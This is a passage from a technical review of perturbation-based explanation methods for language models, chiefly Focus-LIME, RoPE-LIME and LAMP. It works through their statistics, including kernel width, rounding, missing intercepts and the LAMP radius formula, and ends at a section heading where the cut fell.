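Focus-LIME first narrows the search with a proxy model that takes less compute to run than the target model, the one the user wants to explain. It applies LIME to the proxy to score the paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, splits them into sentences and scores those, until only a small part of the document remains. It then gets the coefficients by querying the target model, deleting words only from that part and leaving the rest of the document in place.

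Liu and colleagues tested the method on yes-or-no questions about contracts and scientific papers, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 as the expensive models. They deleted the words it ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. For GPT-4o, deleting the top 100 words lowered the probability by 0.753 on contracts and 0.408 on papers. The drop was 0 on both for plain LIME with 1,000 samples and for an explanation computed entirely on the proxy with 10,000 samples. Using GPT-4o for the first search as well gave drops of 0.761 and 0.413, less than 0.01 larger than with the proxy.

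If "see" lies outside the selected part, it is present in every sample, and the general formula for interactions gives "must" a coefficient of $0.1 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.50$, which is the true effect of deleting "must". If both words lie inside, Focus-LIME still deletes each with a probability of 0.5, and the coefficient is 0.30. Narrowing the selection therefore removes the bias from interactions with the fixed text but not from interactions between the selected words. Those are probably the strongest interactions, since a word's effect often depends on the other words in its clause.

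A second experiment used film reviews averaging 228 words, where the number of features is less of an obstacle. Liu and colleagues fixed the least important word, refitted the surrogate, and repeated the process. At the best step, the drop in probability was 11.4% larger on average than with the full set of words, and 32.2% larger when they deleted only the top ten. This improvement is consistent with the theory, but its size is probably overstated, because they appear to have picked the best step using the same measure they report, and the best of many noisy scores is usually better than the score on a fresh test.

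### Explaining a different model

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model only once, to get its answer. A small open model, Qwen-8B, then calculates how likely that answer would be for each altered version of the prompt. A linear surrogate fitted to these likelihoods gives each word or sentence a score.

The method weights each altered prompt by how far its words lie from those of the original in the open model's internal representation, which also encodes word positions. This distance can take many more values than a count of missing words, but it does not make the deletions any smaller. The kernel width is the median distance in the sample, so half the samples always have a weight of at least 0.37, however far they are from the original. The width adapts to the samples but not to how the model's output curves.

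Picov and Goru marked the five most influential words in each of 50 general-knowledge questions and compared RoPE-LIME's scores with those of gSMILE, an earlier version of LIME for generated text that queries the closed model every time. RoPE-LIME reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.508, and gSMILE reached 0.368. In a second test, on questions that require evidence from several sentences, they compared leave-one-out with a scheme that varies several sentences at once. For prompts with 9 to 11 sentences, leave-one-out had an F1 of 0.272 and varying several sentences had 0.455. This is some evidence for removing several sentences at once when the answer depends on combining facts, although they chose the best settings for each prompt length using the same questions they tested on.

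These scores show that the small model's important words often match the ones people marked, but not that the closed model used those words. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Surrogate Fidelity*. (Their "surrogate" is a whole model that stands in for another, not a linear formula.) They gave eleven models the same yes-or-no reading questions, deleted each sentence of the prompt in turn, and recorded the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. They calculated the squared correlation of these changes between models, which is 1 if one model's changes perfectly predict another's.

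The median squared correlation between two models was 0.718 for their answers, 0.451 for the effects of deleting a sentence, and only 0.168 for the effects of deleting a single word. Much of the agreement on answers came from both models being right. Stand-in models worked better when one sentence clearly supported the answer. In the third of prompts with the strongest support, Qwen 2.5-14B picked out GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other prompts. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time on the strongly supported prompts.

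This favours Focus-LIME's use of a proxy over RoPE-LIME's. A proxy that often finds the right sentence can narrow the search, and querying the expensive model can then correct the proxy's mistakes within the selected text. A proxy's word-level scores are much weaker evidence about the closed model.

### Varying answers and rounded probabilities

The random noise in a language model's output depends on how the user gets a number from it. Some companies provide the probabilities of the most likely next words, from which a user can compute the log-odds. Chlenski and colleagues repeated their measurements five times and found that the highest squared correlation between models that the noise would allow was at least 0.913. If this is the squared correlation between two repeats, noise accounts for at most about 4% of the variance in the measured effects. The differences between models are far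 larger, so noise cannot explain them.

Many users cannot see the model's probabilities, and Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families for this reason. Someone who sees only a yes or a no can estimate the probability by asking many times and counting the answers. If the true probability is 0.6, a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.49, and getting the standard deviation of the average down to 0.02, the noise assumed in the triage example, takes 600 repeats of every altered input. Comparing generated passages is harder still. Picov and Goru point out that a small change to a prompt can greatly change the model's text, which is why they keep the answer fixed.

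A cheaper option is to ask the model to state its probability, but it may then answer only in round figures. If it rounds to the nearest 0.05, the error can be anything from −0.025 to 0.025. With all errors in that range equally likely, the standard deviation is

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.014.$$

This error is calculated, not measured on a particular model, and any variation between repeated answers would add to it. It is smaller than the 0.02 in the triage example, but it behaves differently as the radius shrinks. Repeating the query will not reduce it if the model always gives the same rounded answer.

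Suppose the triage model's unrounded output is exactly 0.60 for a patient at 38 °C and rises by 0.10 per half degree. Any change of less than 0.125 °C leaves the rounded answer at 0.60, so the fitted slope is zero. If the unrounded output is 0.624 instead, a rise of 0.05 °C changes the answer to 0.65, while a fall of 0.05 °C leaves it at 0.60. The fitted slope is then 0.25 per half degree, two and a half times the true value.

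Rounding therefore limits how small the radius can usefully be. At the midpoint of the logistic curve, where the output is 0.50, the earlier formula gives a best radius of 0.52 for 100 queries if rounding is the only source of error. The outputs then cover about five rounding steps, so treating the errors as random is reasonable. The formula gives ever smaller radii as the number of queries grows, but below a radius of 0.1 every answer is 0.50, and the slope can't be estimated with any number of queries.

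The floor is higher for weak features. A feature with a tenth of another's slope has to move ten times as far to change the rounded answer by itself, and its effect may curve considerably over that distance. Changing several features together can help, because the stronger ones move the output across the rounding boundaries and the weak feature then shifts how often the output falls on each side. Variation between repeated answers can also help. If the unrounded probability varies by a few hundredths between queries, the average of many rounded answers comes close to the true mean. A somewhat noisy model can therefore be easier to explain at a small radius than one that always repeats the same round number.

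## LAMP, 2025: a surrogate fitted to the model's stated reasons

LAMP (Local Attribution Mapping Probe) leaves the text unchanged, which avoids the problem of deleting words. Chen and colleagues ask a language model for the reasons behind its answer and a weight for the importance of each reason. They then change the weights and record how the model's reported probability changes. Because the weights can change by any amount, small perturbations are possible again, but the surrogate now describes how the model responds to a list of weights in its prompt. On average, the surrogates account for between 16% and 42% of the variance in the outputs, and part of that would appear even if the outputs were pure noise.

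### From a review to five coefficients

One of the paper's film reviews is about a black comedy called *Play Dead*. The reviewer finds it uninteresting, mean-spirited, short of laughs and full of unhinged characters, but is kinder about one of the actors. The example below uses this review, but the factors, weights and probabilities are invented.

Chen and colleagues first give the model the review and ask for the probability that it is positive, five reasons, and an importance weight for each reason. The reasons vary from run to run, so they send the same prompt ten times and collect 50 reasons, called factors. Many of these repeat each other in different words, so in another prompt they supply the review and all 50 factors, without the verdicts, and ask for the five main themes. The model then receives those themes as fixed factors and returns a weight for each, and these five weights form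 the explained point.

Next, Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by its own random number close to one. They send the model the review, the five factors and the new weights, and ask for a probability based on the factors and their importance. If the multipliers lie between 0.75 and 1.25, one such query might look like this:

| Factor | Original weight | Multiplier | Weight sent to the model |
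|---|---|---|---|
| Few laughs | 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Mean-spirited tone | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Dull story | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Unhinged characters | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| One good performance | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

The model might return 0.11 for these weights, compared with 0.10 for the original ones. After 50 queries with different multipliers, a least-squares regression of the probabilities on the weights gives five coefficients. An explanation takes at least 62 queries in all, but Chen and colleagues sent the 50 perturbed ones in parallel, which took 1.2 seconds on average.

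The stated weights show only how important each factor is, and the coefficients show whether increasing a factor's weight raises or lowers the reported probability. A coefficient of 0.07 for the good performance would mean that raising its weight from 0.30 to 0.40 raises the reported probability by 0.007. A negative coefficient for the lack of laughs would mean that the model lowers the probability when the prompt gives that factor more weight.

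Multiplying the weights is practical because the prompt does not specify a scale, and the same multipliers work whether the model scores importance from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 10. But multiplying changes small weights very little. In the example, the weight for the lack of laughs can change by 0.20 in either direction and the weight for the performance by only 0.075, so noise affects the performance's coefficient 2.7 times as much. A weight of zero never changes.

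### What the perturbation changes

The review is the same in all 50 queries. In the first stage the model read it and produced the weights, but in the second it receives weights and an instruction to use them. LAMP's decision surface therefore describes how the reported probability depends on the weights in the prompt, which may differ from how the model reached its original verdict.

Suppose the lack of laughs did not affect the model's first judgment of the review, and the model listed it only because reviewers often complain about it. The model might still lower its probability when a prompt says that the lack of laughs is very important, and LAMP would then give that factor a large negative coefficient. Conversely, a model that described its reasons accurately might judge the review from its text alone each time and ignore the weights, so LAMP would wrongly give every factor a coefficient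 of zero.

Chen and colleagues claim only that LAMP can help assess whether a model appears to behave consistently with its explanations. They work with stated factors because deleting a word doesn't always change the model's rationale in a meaningful way. This is a fair criticism of LIME, but LAMP has a similar limitation, since a change in a stated weight doesn't always correspond to a meaningful change in the review. Chen and colleagues also tested the surrogates on rewritten reviews, where the text itself changes.

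### How well the surrogates fit

Chen and colleagues tested four models on three tasks. The first was to decide whether film reviews were positive. The second was to label prompts as harmless or controversial, using a collection that tends to make cautious models refuse unnecessarily. The third was to identify hateful comments among texts written by language models. The average R-squared values were:

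| Model | Film reviews | Controversial prompts | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Least squares finds chance patterns even in pure noise. With five useless predictors and 50 queries, the expected R-squared is $5/49$, or about 0.10. The usual correction for this is

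$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-d-1},$$

where $n$ is 50 and $d$ is 5. It lowers the best average in the table from 0.42 to 0.35 and the worst from 0.16 to 0.06.

Even an average of 0.16 is too high to be noise. Chen and colleagues fitted 529 surrogates, or roughly 40 for each pairing of model and task, and the average R-squared of that many noise-only fits would rarely differ from 0.10 by more than 0.02. The weights therefore influence the outputs in all twelve cases. The evidence is weaker for a single explanation, because one fit needs an R-squared of about 0.22 before a standard test at the 5% level can distinguish it from noise. Five of the twelve averages are no higher than 0.23, so many individual explanations probably fall short of 0.22.

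Chen and colleagues also ran LIME, with words as features and the same reported probabilities as outputs. LIME's average R-squared ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. It was higher than LAMP's in seven of the twelve cases, lower in three and equal in two. These scores are weak evidence of which explanation is better, because LIME usually had far more features, which raises R-squared by chance, and because its surrogate predicts the effect of removing words, while LAMP's predicts the effect of changing weights.

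All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released newer generations. The later version of the paper adds two open models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, whose average R-squared on hate speech was 0.41 and 0.37, about twice that of the commercial models. No one appears to have published a repeat on models from 2026. A newer model might follow the weights more closely because it is better at following instructions, or ignore them because it relies more on its own reading of the text.

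### Five factors or fifty

Chen and colleagues checked the merging step by comparing surrogates with five factors and surrogates with all 50. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients. For a regression with $k$ coefficients it is, up to a constant,

$$n \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{n}\right) + k \ln n,$$

and lower is better. The five-factor surrogates had the lower BIC on every data set. Chen and colleagues conclude that the decision surface has few important dimensions.

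The larger surrogate has to fit much better to win this comparison. With 200 queries, for example, the 45 extra factors would have to cut the squared error by more than two-thirds to offset their penalty. If five factors gave an R-squared of 0.30, 50 factors would need about 0.79. Many of the 50 repeat each other, so they would be unlikely to improve the fit that much even if the surface had a dozen important dimensions.

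With 50 queries, the number LAMP normally uses, a linear function of 50 factors can usually reproduce every output exactly. The squared error is then zero, and BIC is undefined because it uses the logarithm of that error. The comparison therefore needed either more queries or some other restriction on the larger fit.

BIC is also designed to compare fits to the same outputs. Prompts with five weights and prompts with 50 are different questions, and the model's outputs may be more erratic for one than for the other. Merging the factors is still useful in practice because a reader can take in five coefficients much more easily than 50 overlapping ones.

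### Flat surfaces

The surrogates fitted better when the model was unsure. Chen and colleagues called an output confident if it was below 0.2 or above 0.8, and compared the average R-squared for confident and unsure outputs. Each cell gives the confident value first:

| Model | Film reviews | Controversial prompts | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.386 / 0.585 | 0.340 / 0.466 | 0.158 / 0.311 |
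| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.255 / 0.584 | 0.248 / 0.271 | 0.223 / 0.349 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.239 / 0.393 | 0.196 / 0.237 | 0.158 / 0.268 |
| Mistral Large | 0.272 / 0.477 | 0.235 / 0.290 | 0.195 / 0.216 |

The second number is higher in all twelve cells, but some of the numbers come from very few texts. Gemini's overall average for film reviews was 0.26, almost the same as its average for confident outputs. If the overall average is unweighted, at most about 3% of the reviews can have been in the unsure group, so the value of 0.584 may come from only one or two reviews.

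Chen and colleagues attribute the low values to flatness. When a model's output is nearly certain, its probability hardly changes with the weights, so the surrogate has little variation to explain. They found the coefficients were generally larger for uncertain outputs and small for outputs near 0. The pattern varied more for outputs near 1, where some models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could still respond noticeably.

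Flatness alone cannot lower R-squared, though. On an exactly linear surface without noise, R-squared is 1 however gentle the slope, because the variation the line explains and the total variation shrink together. A gentler slope lowers R-squared only if the outputs also vary for another reason, and that variation does not shrink with the slope. Random differences between repeated answers or rounding could cause such variation.

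In the *Play Dead* example, the multipliers are uniform between 0.75 and 1.25, so each has a variance of about 0.021. Suppose that for a review with an output of 0.50, doubling any one weight would change the output by 0.06 if the surface stayed straight that far. The five factors together then contribute a variance of 0.000375. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 contributes 0.0004, and R-squared is

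$$\frac{0.000375}{0.000375 + 0.0004} \approx 0.48.$$

The *Play Dead* review has an output of 0.10. If the outputs follow a logistic curve, the slopes there are 36% as steep, so doubling a weight changes the output by about 0.022. The variance from the factors falls to 0.000049 while the noise stays the same, and R-squared drops to 0.11. The line is as good a description of the surface as before, apart from the slight bend of the logistic curve. (These figures leave out the chance patterns that add to R-squared in a sample of 50.)

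Rounding could remove all variation in the output. The slopes in this example move the output by only about 0.007 in a typical query, so a model that rounded to the nearest 0.05 would return 0.10 almost every time. Chen and colleagues report that 34 of their 529 surrogates had an R-squared of zero. Fitting five predictors to noisy outputs almost never gives an R-squared of zero, so in these cases the model probably returned the same probability for every set of weights. A user would see five coefficients of zero and could not tell whether the factors had no effect or an effect too small to show after rounding.

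### The linearity test

Because a low R-squared can come from noise or from curvature, Chen and colleagues also used a test for curvature. *Testing for functional misspecification in regression analysis* (Harvey and Collier, 1977) introduced the test for ordinary regressions. It fits a line to the first few observations, uses it to predict the next one and records the error. It then adds that observation, refits the line and predicts the one after, continuing to the end of the data. A t-test checks whether these errors, called recursive residuals once they are put on a common scale, average zero.

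The test did not reject linearity for 466 of the 529 surrogates. Chen and colleagues report a share of about 94% after excluding the 34 surrogates with an R-squared of zero. These figures agree only if none of the 34 were among the 466, perhaps because the test is undefined when all the outputs are identical. That leaves 29 rejections among 495 surrogates. At the usual 5% level, the test would reject about 25 of 495 perfectly linear surfaces by chance, so the result shows almost no sign of curvature.

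However, the test may have had little chance of finding any, because it depends on the order of the observations. If the surface is a bowl and the observations run from the lowest value of a feature to the highest, each new point lies above the line fitted to the earlier ones, so the errors are mostly positive. R Documentation's *Harvey-Collier Test* explains that a convex or concave relationship should move the mean error away from zero, and notes that the function assumes the data are already in order unless the user supplies a variable to sort by. The equivalent function in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, also leaves the order unchanged by default.

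LAMP draws its perturbations at random, so they have no natural order. A new point may come from the edge of the bowl, where the surface is above the line, or from the middle, where it is below. The positive and negative errors then roughly cancel, and the test rejects linearity about as often for a strongly curved surface as for a straight one. Chen and colleagues describe the test without mentioning sorting. If they did not sort the points, we would expect a rejection rate of around 5% whatever the shape of the surface.

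Sorting would help, but with five factors there is no single right order, and sorting by the weight of one factor mainly reveals curvature along that factor. A more direct check, which doesn't depend on order, is to add the squares of the five weights to the regression and test whether the fit improves by more than chance. Adding the ten cross-products would also cover interactions, but the regression would then have to estimate 21 coefficients from 50 noisy outputs and would detect only strong curvature.

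Even a properly sorted test that failed to reject linearity would show only that any curvature was too weak to detect through the noise. With most of the variance unexplained, the surface could still curve a fair amount. A flat surface, where the weights have no effect, would also pass as easily as a steep straight one.

### The missing intercept

The formula that Chen and colleagues give for the regression chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

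$$\lVert X\beta - y \rVert^2,$$

where $X$ contains the weights and $y$ the reported probabilities. It shows no intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of the surrogate. Elsewhere the paper adds the model's output at the original weights as a constant, and compares the surrogates with an "intercept only" baseline. The formula is harmless if $X$ includes a column of ones, which is a common convention. Without one, the coefficients would be badly wrong.

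Take a flat surface, where the model returns the probability $c$ whatever the weights. All five coefficients should be zero. A regression without an intercept has no constant with which to reproduce $c$, so it has to build that level out of the weights. If all five original weights equal $w$ and the multipliers range from $1-r$ to $1+r$, each coefficient comes out, with many queries, as

$$\beta_j = \frac{c}{w\,(5 + r^2/3)} \approx \frac{c}{5w}.$$

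If the weights differ, each factor's own weight $w_j$ replaces $w$ in the formula. For the *Play Dead* review, a flat surface at 0.10 would give the lack of laughs a coefficient of about 0.025 and the good performance about 0.067. Every factor would appear to make the review more positive, and the factors with the smallest stated weights would get the largest coefficients. With a flat surface at 0.95, the same two coefficients would be about 0.24 and 0.63.

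The published R-squared values suggest that this did not happen. When a regression has no intercept, software usually measures the variation of the outputs from zero instead of from their mean. With that convention, R-squared on the flat surface, with multipliers from 0.75 to 1.25, would be about 0.996, far above anything in the tables. If the variation were measured from the mean, R-squared would be negative once a little noise was present.

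Another formula in the paper computes the coefficients from the changes in the weights and the raw outputs, again without a constant, and adds the output's level afterwards. Because the changes average zero in expectation, these coefficients are correct on average. But 50 random changes never balance perfectly, and the imbalance causes errors proportional to the output's level. For *Play Dead*, the errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, compared with slopes of about 0.02, both measured per doubling of a weight. At an output of 0.90, the errors would be nine times as large. Subtracting the mean output before the regression, or including a constant, prevents these errors.

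Leaving out the constant in either formula would make the coefficients larger when the output is near 1 than when it is near 0. Chen and colleagues found this pattern and interpreted it as a sign that some models remain responsive when they give confident positive answers. Refitting the same outputs with an explicit intercept would show whether the pattern is real.

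## The LAMP radius rule and its measured effect

A linear surrogate can describe the model only near its original weights, so Chen and colleagues limit how far the perturbed weights may move. They estimate how strongly the decision surface bends and how noisy the outputs are, calculate a radius from these estimates, and discard any perturbation outside it. Statisticians call this a plug-in rule. Ruppert, Sheather and Wand (1995) noted that such rules had performed more reliably than competing methods in ordinary curve fitting. LAMP's version has errors that widen the radius, and it minimises the error in the surrogate's level, not in its coefficients. In practice, the rule removed few points, and R-squared rose by more than their removal can easily explain.

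### How the formula works

To measure the bending, Chen and colleagues fit a quadratic model to the outputs:

$$y_i = \beta^\top \delta_i + \delta_i^\top H \delta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\delta_i$ lists the changes to the weights in query $i$. With five factors, the model has five linear terms, five squares and ten cross-products. They summarise the matrix $H$ by its Frobenius norm $\lVert H\rVert$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and use the variance of the residuals as $\sigma^2$. They then write the expected squared error at radius $r$ as

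$$\text{MSE}(r) = \frac{\lVert H\rVert^2 r^4}{36} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n r^d}.$$

The first term is the squared bias. A plane tangent to the surface at the original weights differs from it elsewhere by $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, which averages $\operatorname{tr}(H)\,r^2/6$ over the window. Squaring this average gives $\operatorname{tr}(H)^2 r^4/36$, and Chen and colleagues replace $\operatorname{tr}(H)^2$ with $\lVert H\rVert^2$. The second term is the noise variance divided by the number of points in the window. They take this number to be proportional to $n r^d$.

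The error is smallest where its derivative is zero:

$$\frac{\lVert H\rVert^2 r^3}{9} - \frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n r^{d+1}} = 0.$$

Solving for $r$ gives the LAMP radius:

$$r^* = \left(\frac{9d\,\sigma^2}{n\lVert H\rVert^2}\right)^{\frac{1}{4+d}}.$$

With five factors, 50 queries, a noise standard deviation of 0.05 and $\lVert H\rVert = 1$, the fraction in brackets is 0.00225, and the radius is its ninth root, 0.51. At that radius, the formula gives an error of 0.043 from curvature and 0.038 from noise. The table shows the effect of changing one input.

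| Change | $r^*$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| $\sigma$ doubles to 0.10 | 0.59 |
| $n$ doubles to 100 | 0.47 |
| $\lVert H\rVert$ doubles to 2 | 0.44 |
| $\lVert H\rVert$ rises to 10 | 0.30 |
| $\lVert H\rVert$ falls to 0.1 | 0.85 |
| $d$ doubles to 10 | 0.68 |

Because of the ninth root, the radius changes little when the quantities in the formula change. Halving it, for example, would take 512 times as many queries. This limits the effect of bad estimates, but the radius also barely adapts to the model. Gaudel and colleagues found that the best width varied 200-fold across three inputs to the same network. With five factors, $\lVert H\rVert$ would have to vary by a factor of about 20 billion for the LAMP formula to produce that range.

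### Level or coefficients

The bias term $\operatorname{tr}(H)\,r^2/6$ is exactly the error in the surrogate's fitted constant. But people who read a LAMP explanation look at the coefficients, which the Hessian does not bias under symmetric perturbations.

The formula can therefore miss a serious error in a coefficient. At the midpoint of the logistic curve, symmetry makes the squared term of a fitted quadratic zero, so the formula sets no limit on the radius. But a wide window makes the fitted slope there much too small.

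The bias term is easier to defend as a rough measure of overall fit. If the surrogate has its own constant term, curvature leaves a variance of $\lVert H\rVert^2 r^4/45$ around the best plane when each factor bends separately, and $\lVert H\rVert^2 r^4/18$ when all the bending comes from interactions. LAMP's $1/36$ lies between the two. The Frobenius norm is also nonzero for a saddle, which bends upwards along one factor and equally downwards along another and so has zero trace. In the worked example, R-squared peaks at a radius between 0.46 and 0.58, and $r^*$ happens to fall in that range. With 500 queries, though, $r^*$ would drop to 0.39 and the peak would stay where it is.

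### Two missing factors

Chen and colleagues justify replacing $\operatorname{tr}(H)^2$ with $\lVert H\rVert^2$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and call the result a more conservative estimate of the bias. The inequality actually gives

$$\operatorname{tr}(H)^2 \le d\,\lVert H\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the surface has a second derivative of 1 along each of the five factors and no interactions. The trace is 5, so its square is 25, but $\lVert H\rVert^2$ is 5. The supposed upper bound is a fifth of the quantity it should exceed. Restoring the factor $d$ cancels the $d$ in the formula for the radius and leaves $9\sigma^2/(n\lVert H\rVert^2)$ inside the brackets.

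The fitted model also leaves out the one half in front of the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion, so its $H$ is half the Hessian. On the curve $x^2/2$, for example, the second derivative is 1 but the fitted coefficient is 0.5. The estimated $\lVert H\rVert^2$ is therefore a quarter of the value that the error formula requires. Chen and colleagues do not mention doubling the fitted $H$. They may have done so in their code, which they said they planned to release.

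Together the two omissions can understate the squared bias by a factor of 20. The radius depends on the ninth root of this factor, so it can be up to about 39% too large. If the fitted $\lVert H\rVert$ is 1, the corrected radius is 0.36 instead of 0.51. The squared bias in the level can then be 3.8 times as large at the LAMP radius as at the corrected one. These figures are for the worst case, since the missing $d$ causes a smaller error when the surface bends unequally along the factors or in opposite directions.

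Like the linear fit's formula, the quadratic model has no constant term. Fitting it to raw probabilities would make a flat surface look curved. For perturbations of up to 0.25 and a flat surface at 0.90, the coefficient on each squared weight would be about 7.4. Chen and colleagues derive the bias for a line through the original output, so they may well have subtracted that output before fitting the quadratic.

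### The borrowed variance

The variance term is derived for a local average, which fits a constant and no slopes. Chen and colleagues considered the derivation for a local linear fit too long for the paper and used the simpler result by analogy. The analogy is reasonable for the level. Taylor (2012) explains in *Strategies for mean and modal multivariate local regression* that the two fits have variances of the same size in the interior of a large data set. In simulations with 150 points and two predictors, the linear fit was more variable than the local average near the edges. The analogy fails for the slopes because, with a fixed pool of data, their variance grows like $1/r^{d+2}$ as the window shrinks.

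LAMP has fewer perturbations to work with at a narrow radius only because Chen and colleagues discard some without replacing them. The user can generate replacements by sending new queries, so LAMP does not need a fixed pool.

Even for a fixed pool, the formula omits the density of the data around the point of interest. The variance that Taylor gives, following Ruppert and Wand, also depends on this density. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the 50 perturbations are spread evenly over changes of up to 1 in every weight. Under that assumption, a radius of 0.51 would keep fewer than two of the 50 points, but a linear fit with a constant needs at least six.

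The omission also makes the radius depend on the importance scale, which LAMP's prompt lets the model choose. Suppose the model in the worked example had scored importance from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, with an otherwise identical surface. Every second derivative would be 100 times smaller, so $\lVert H\rVert$ would be 0.01 and the formula would give a radius of 1.41. That is 0.14 on the original scale, not 0.51.

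If the user first draws the perturbations with a radius of $r_0$, a narrower window contains about $n(r/r_0)^d$ of them. Using that count in the variance term gives

$$r^* = \left(\frac{9d\,\sigma^2\, r_0^{\,d}}{n\lVert H\rVert^2}\right)^{\frac{1}{4+d}},$$

which changes with the units as it should. For $r_0 = 0.25$, the radius in the worked example falls from 0.51 to 0.24. Correcting the two missing factors as well reduces it to 0.17. Only about seven of the 50 points would then remain to estimate six coefficients, so a user who wanted that radius would have to send new queries.

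### Estimating the curvature

Any plug-in rule depends on its estimate of the curvature. The textbook chapter *4.3 Bandwidth selection* describes a common version for one predictor, which estimates the curvature from a fourth-degree polynomial fitted to all the data. The resulting width depends strongly on how well this polynomial follows the true curve. In the chapter's example with 250 points from a rapidly oscillating curve, this rule gives a width of 0.349, while a more elaborate rule that fits separate polynomials to blocks of the data gives 0.052.

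LAMP's quadratic is less flexible than the fourth-degree polynomial because it assumes the same curvature everywhere in the window. Taylor cites Fan and Gijbels' advice to use a polynomial one degree higher than the derivative of interest, which means a cubic for second derivatives. A full cubic in five factors has 56 coefficients, too many to determine from 50 outputs.

Statisticians working with several predictors had already faced this difficulty. *Multivariate plug-in bandwidth for local linear regression* (Yang and Tschernig, 1997) estimated the second derivatives from a local quadratic fit without cross-products. *Multivariate bandwidth selection for local linear regression* (Yang and Tschernig, 1999) used a local cubic fit and left out most of the cross-terms. When a single radius applies to every predictor, the bias in the level depends only on the trace, so it can be estimated without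 the cross-products. Chen and colleagues added ten noisy coefficients to their estimate by switching from the trace to the Frobenius norm.

How much the noise matters depends on the range of the perturbations. If they are uniform up to $r_0$ in each of five weights, and the quadratic model includes a constant, noise adds on average about

$$\frac{101\,\sigma^2}{n\,r_0^4}$$

to the fitted $\lVert H\rVert^2$. (This is the large-sample value, and with only 50 points the true figure is higher.) For $\sigma = 0.05$ and $r_0 = 0.25$, it comes to 1.3. A surface whose true $\lVert H\rVert$ is 1 contributes only 0.25, because the fit returns half the Hessian, so more than four-fifths of the estimate is noise. At $r_0 = 0.5$ the noise adds only 0.08, about a quarter of the total. Overestimating the curvature narrows the radius, which partly offsets the two missing factors, but only by luck.

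On a perfectly straight surface, the whole estimate is noise. Putting the average noise into the LAMP formula cancels both $\sigma^2$ and $n$, which leaves

$$r^* \approx \left(\tfrac{4}{9}\,r_0^4\right)^{1/9}.$$

With $r_0 = 0.25$ this is 0.49, and no points are far enough out to discard. With $r_0 = 2$, which is plausible if the model scores importance out of ten, it is 1.24, and only about five of the 50 points are kept. The surface is equally linear in both cases.

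### What discarding the points did

Chen and colleagues report how much the average R-squared rose when they applied the rule, and how much the variance grew because fewer points remained. They calculate the variance inflation as $n/(n-k)$, where $k$ is the number of points discarded. Each cell gives the rise in R-squared first and the inflation second:

| Model | Film reviews | Controversial prompts | Hate speech |
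|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.029 / 1.0000 | +0.045 / 1.0026 | +0.013 / 1.0870 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.161 / 1.0263 | +0.012 / 1.0012 | +0.046 / 1.0087 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.093 / 1.0331 | +0.021 / 1.0032 | +0.082 / 1.0638 |
| Mistral Large | +0.111 / 1.0629 | +0.014 / 1.0000 | +0.047 / 1.0101 |

R-squared rose in all twelve cases, by between 0.012 and 0.161. Discarding points appears to increase the variance only slightly. The largest inflation in the table, 1.087, corresponds to losing four points in 50, although the accompanying text allows for an increase of up to 20%. The variance of the coefficients rises slightly more than the table suggests, because the discarded points are the outermost and carry the most information about a slope. Losing the outermost four in 50 raises the variance of a slope by about 12%.

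R-squared would rise somewhat even if the points were discarded at random, because five coefficients can fit a smaller sample more closely. With pure noise, reducing the sample from 50 points to 46 raises the expected R-squared from 0.102 to 0.111. This increase accounts for about two-thirds of GPT-4.1-mini's gain on hate speech, but little of the larger gains elsewhere.

Removing curvature does not explain those gains either. On film reviews, R-squared for Mistral Large rose by 0.111 after its surrogates lost about three of every 50 points. If every surrogate lost its three outermost points, the radius shrank by only about 1%. Even if curvature had caused all the unexplained variance, that reduction would raise R-squared by less than 0.005. The increase would be larger if the losses were concentrated in a few surrogates, but it would still fall short of 0.111.

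The gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash on film reviews is even stranger. If its average R-squared of 0.26 is the value after discarding, the value before was about 0.10, which is what five predictors unrelated to the output would give by chance. Yet discarding removed only one or two points in 50 on average, so in a typical surrogate those points would have had to account for more than half of the variation in the outputs. A single stray answer can do that, for example if the model returns 0.90 once and about 0.10 every other time. If such answers come mainly from the most extreme weights, the rule works as an outlier filter, and its success is not evidence for the curvature formula.

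Two cells are inconsistent with the described method. The variance inflation is 1.0000 for GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews and for Mistral Large on controversial prompts, but R-squared rose by 0.029 and 0.014, respectively. Discarding one point multiplies a single surrogate's variance by $50/49$, or 1.0204, so values such as 1.0012 must be averages over many surrogates. With roughly 40 surrogates in a cell, discarding one point from one surrogate would raise the average to about 1.0005. Chen and colleagues therefore apparently discarded no points in these two cells, and R-squared should not have changed, because the regressions used the same points.

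The comparison must therefore have differed in some other way. Chen and colleagues may have sent new queries at the adjusted radius. Ordinary variation between the two batches could then explain gains of this size, since most of their average R-squared values have a margin of 0.03. But chance alone is a poor explanation for twelve rises out of twelve, which it would produce only about once in 4,000 tries.

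### A cleaner test

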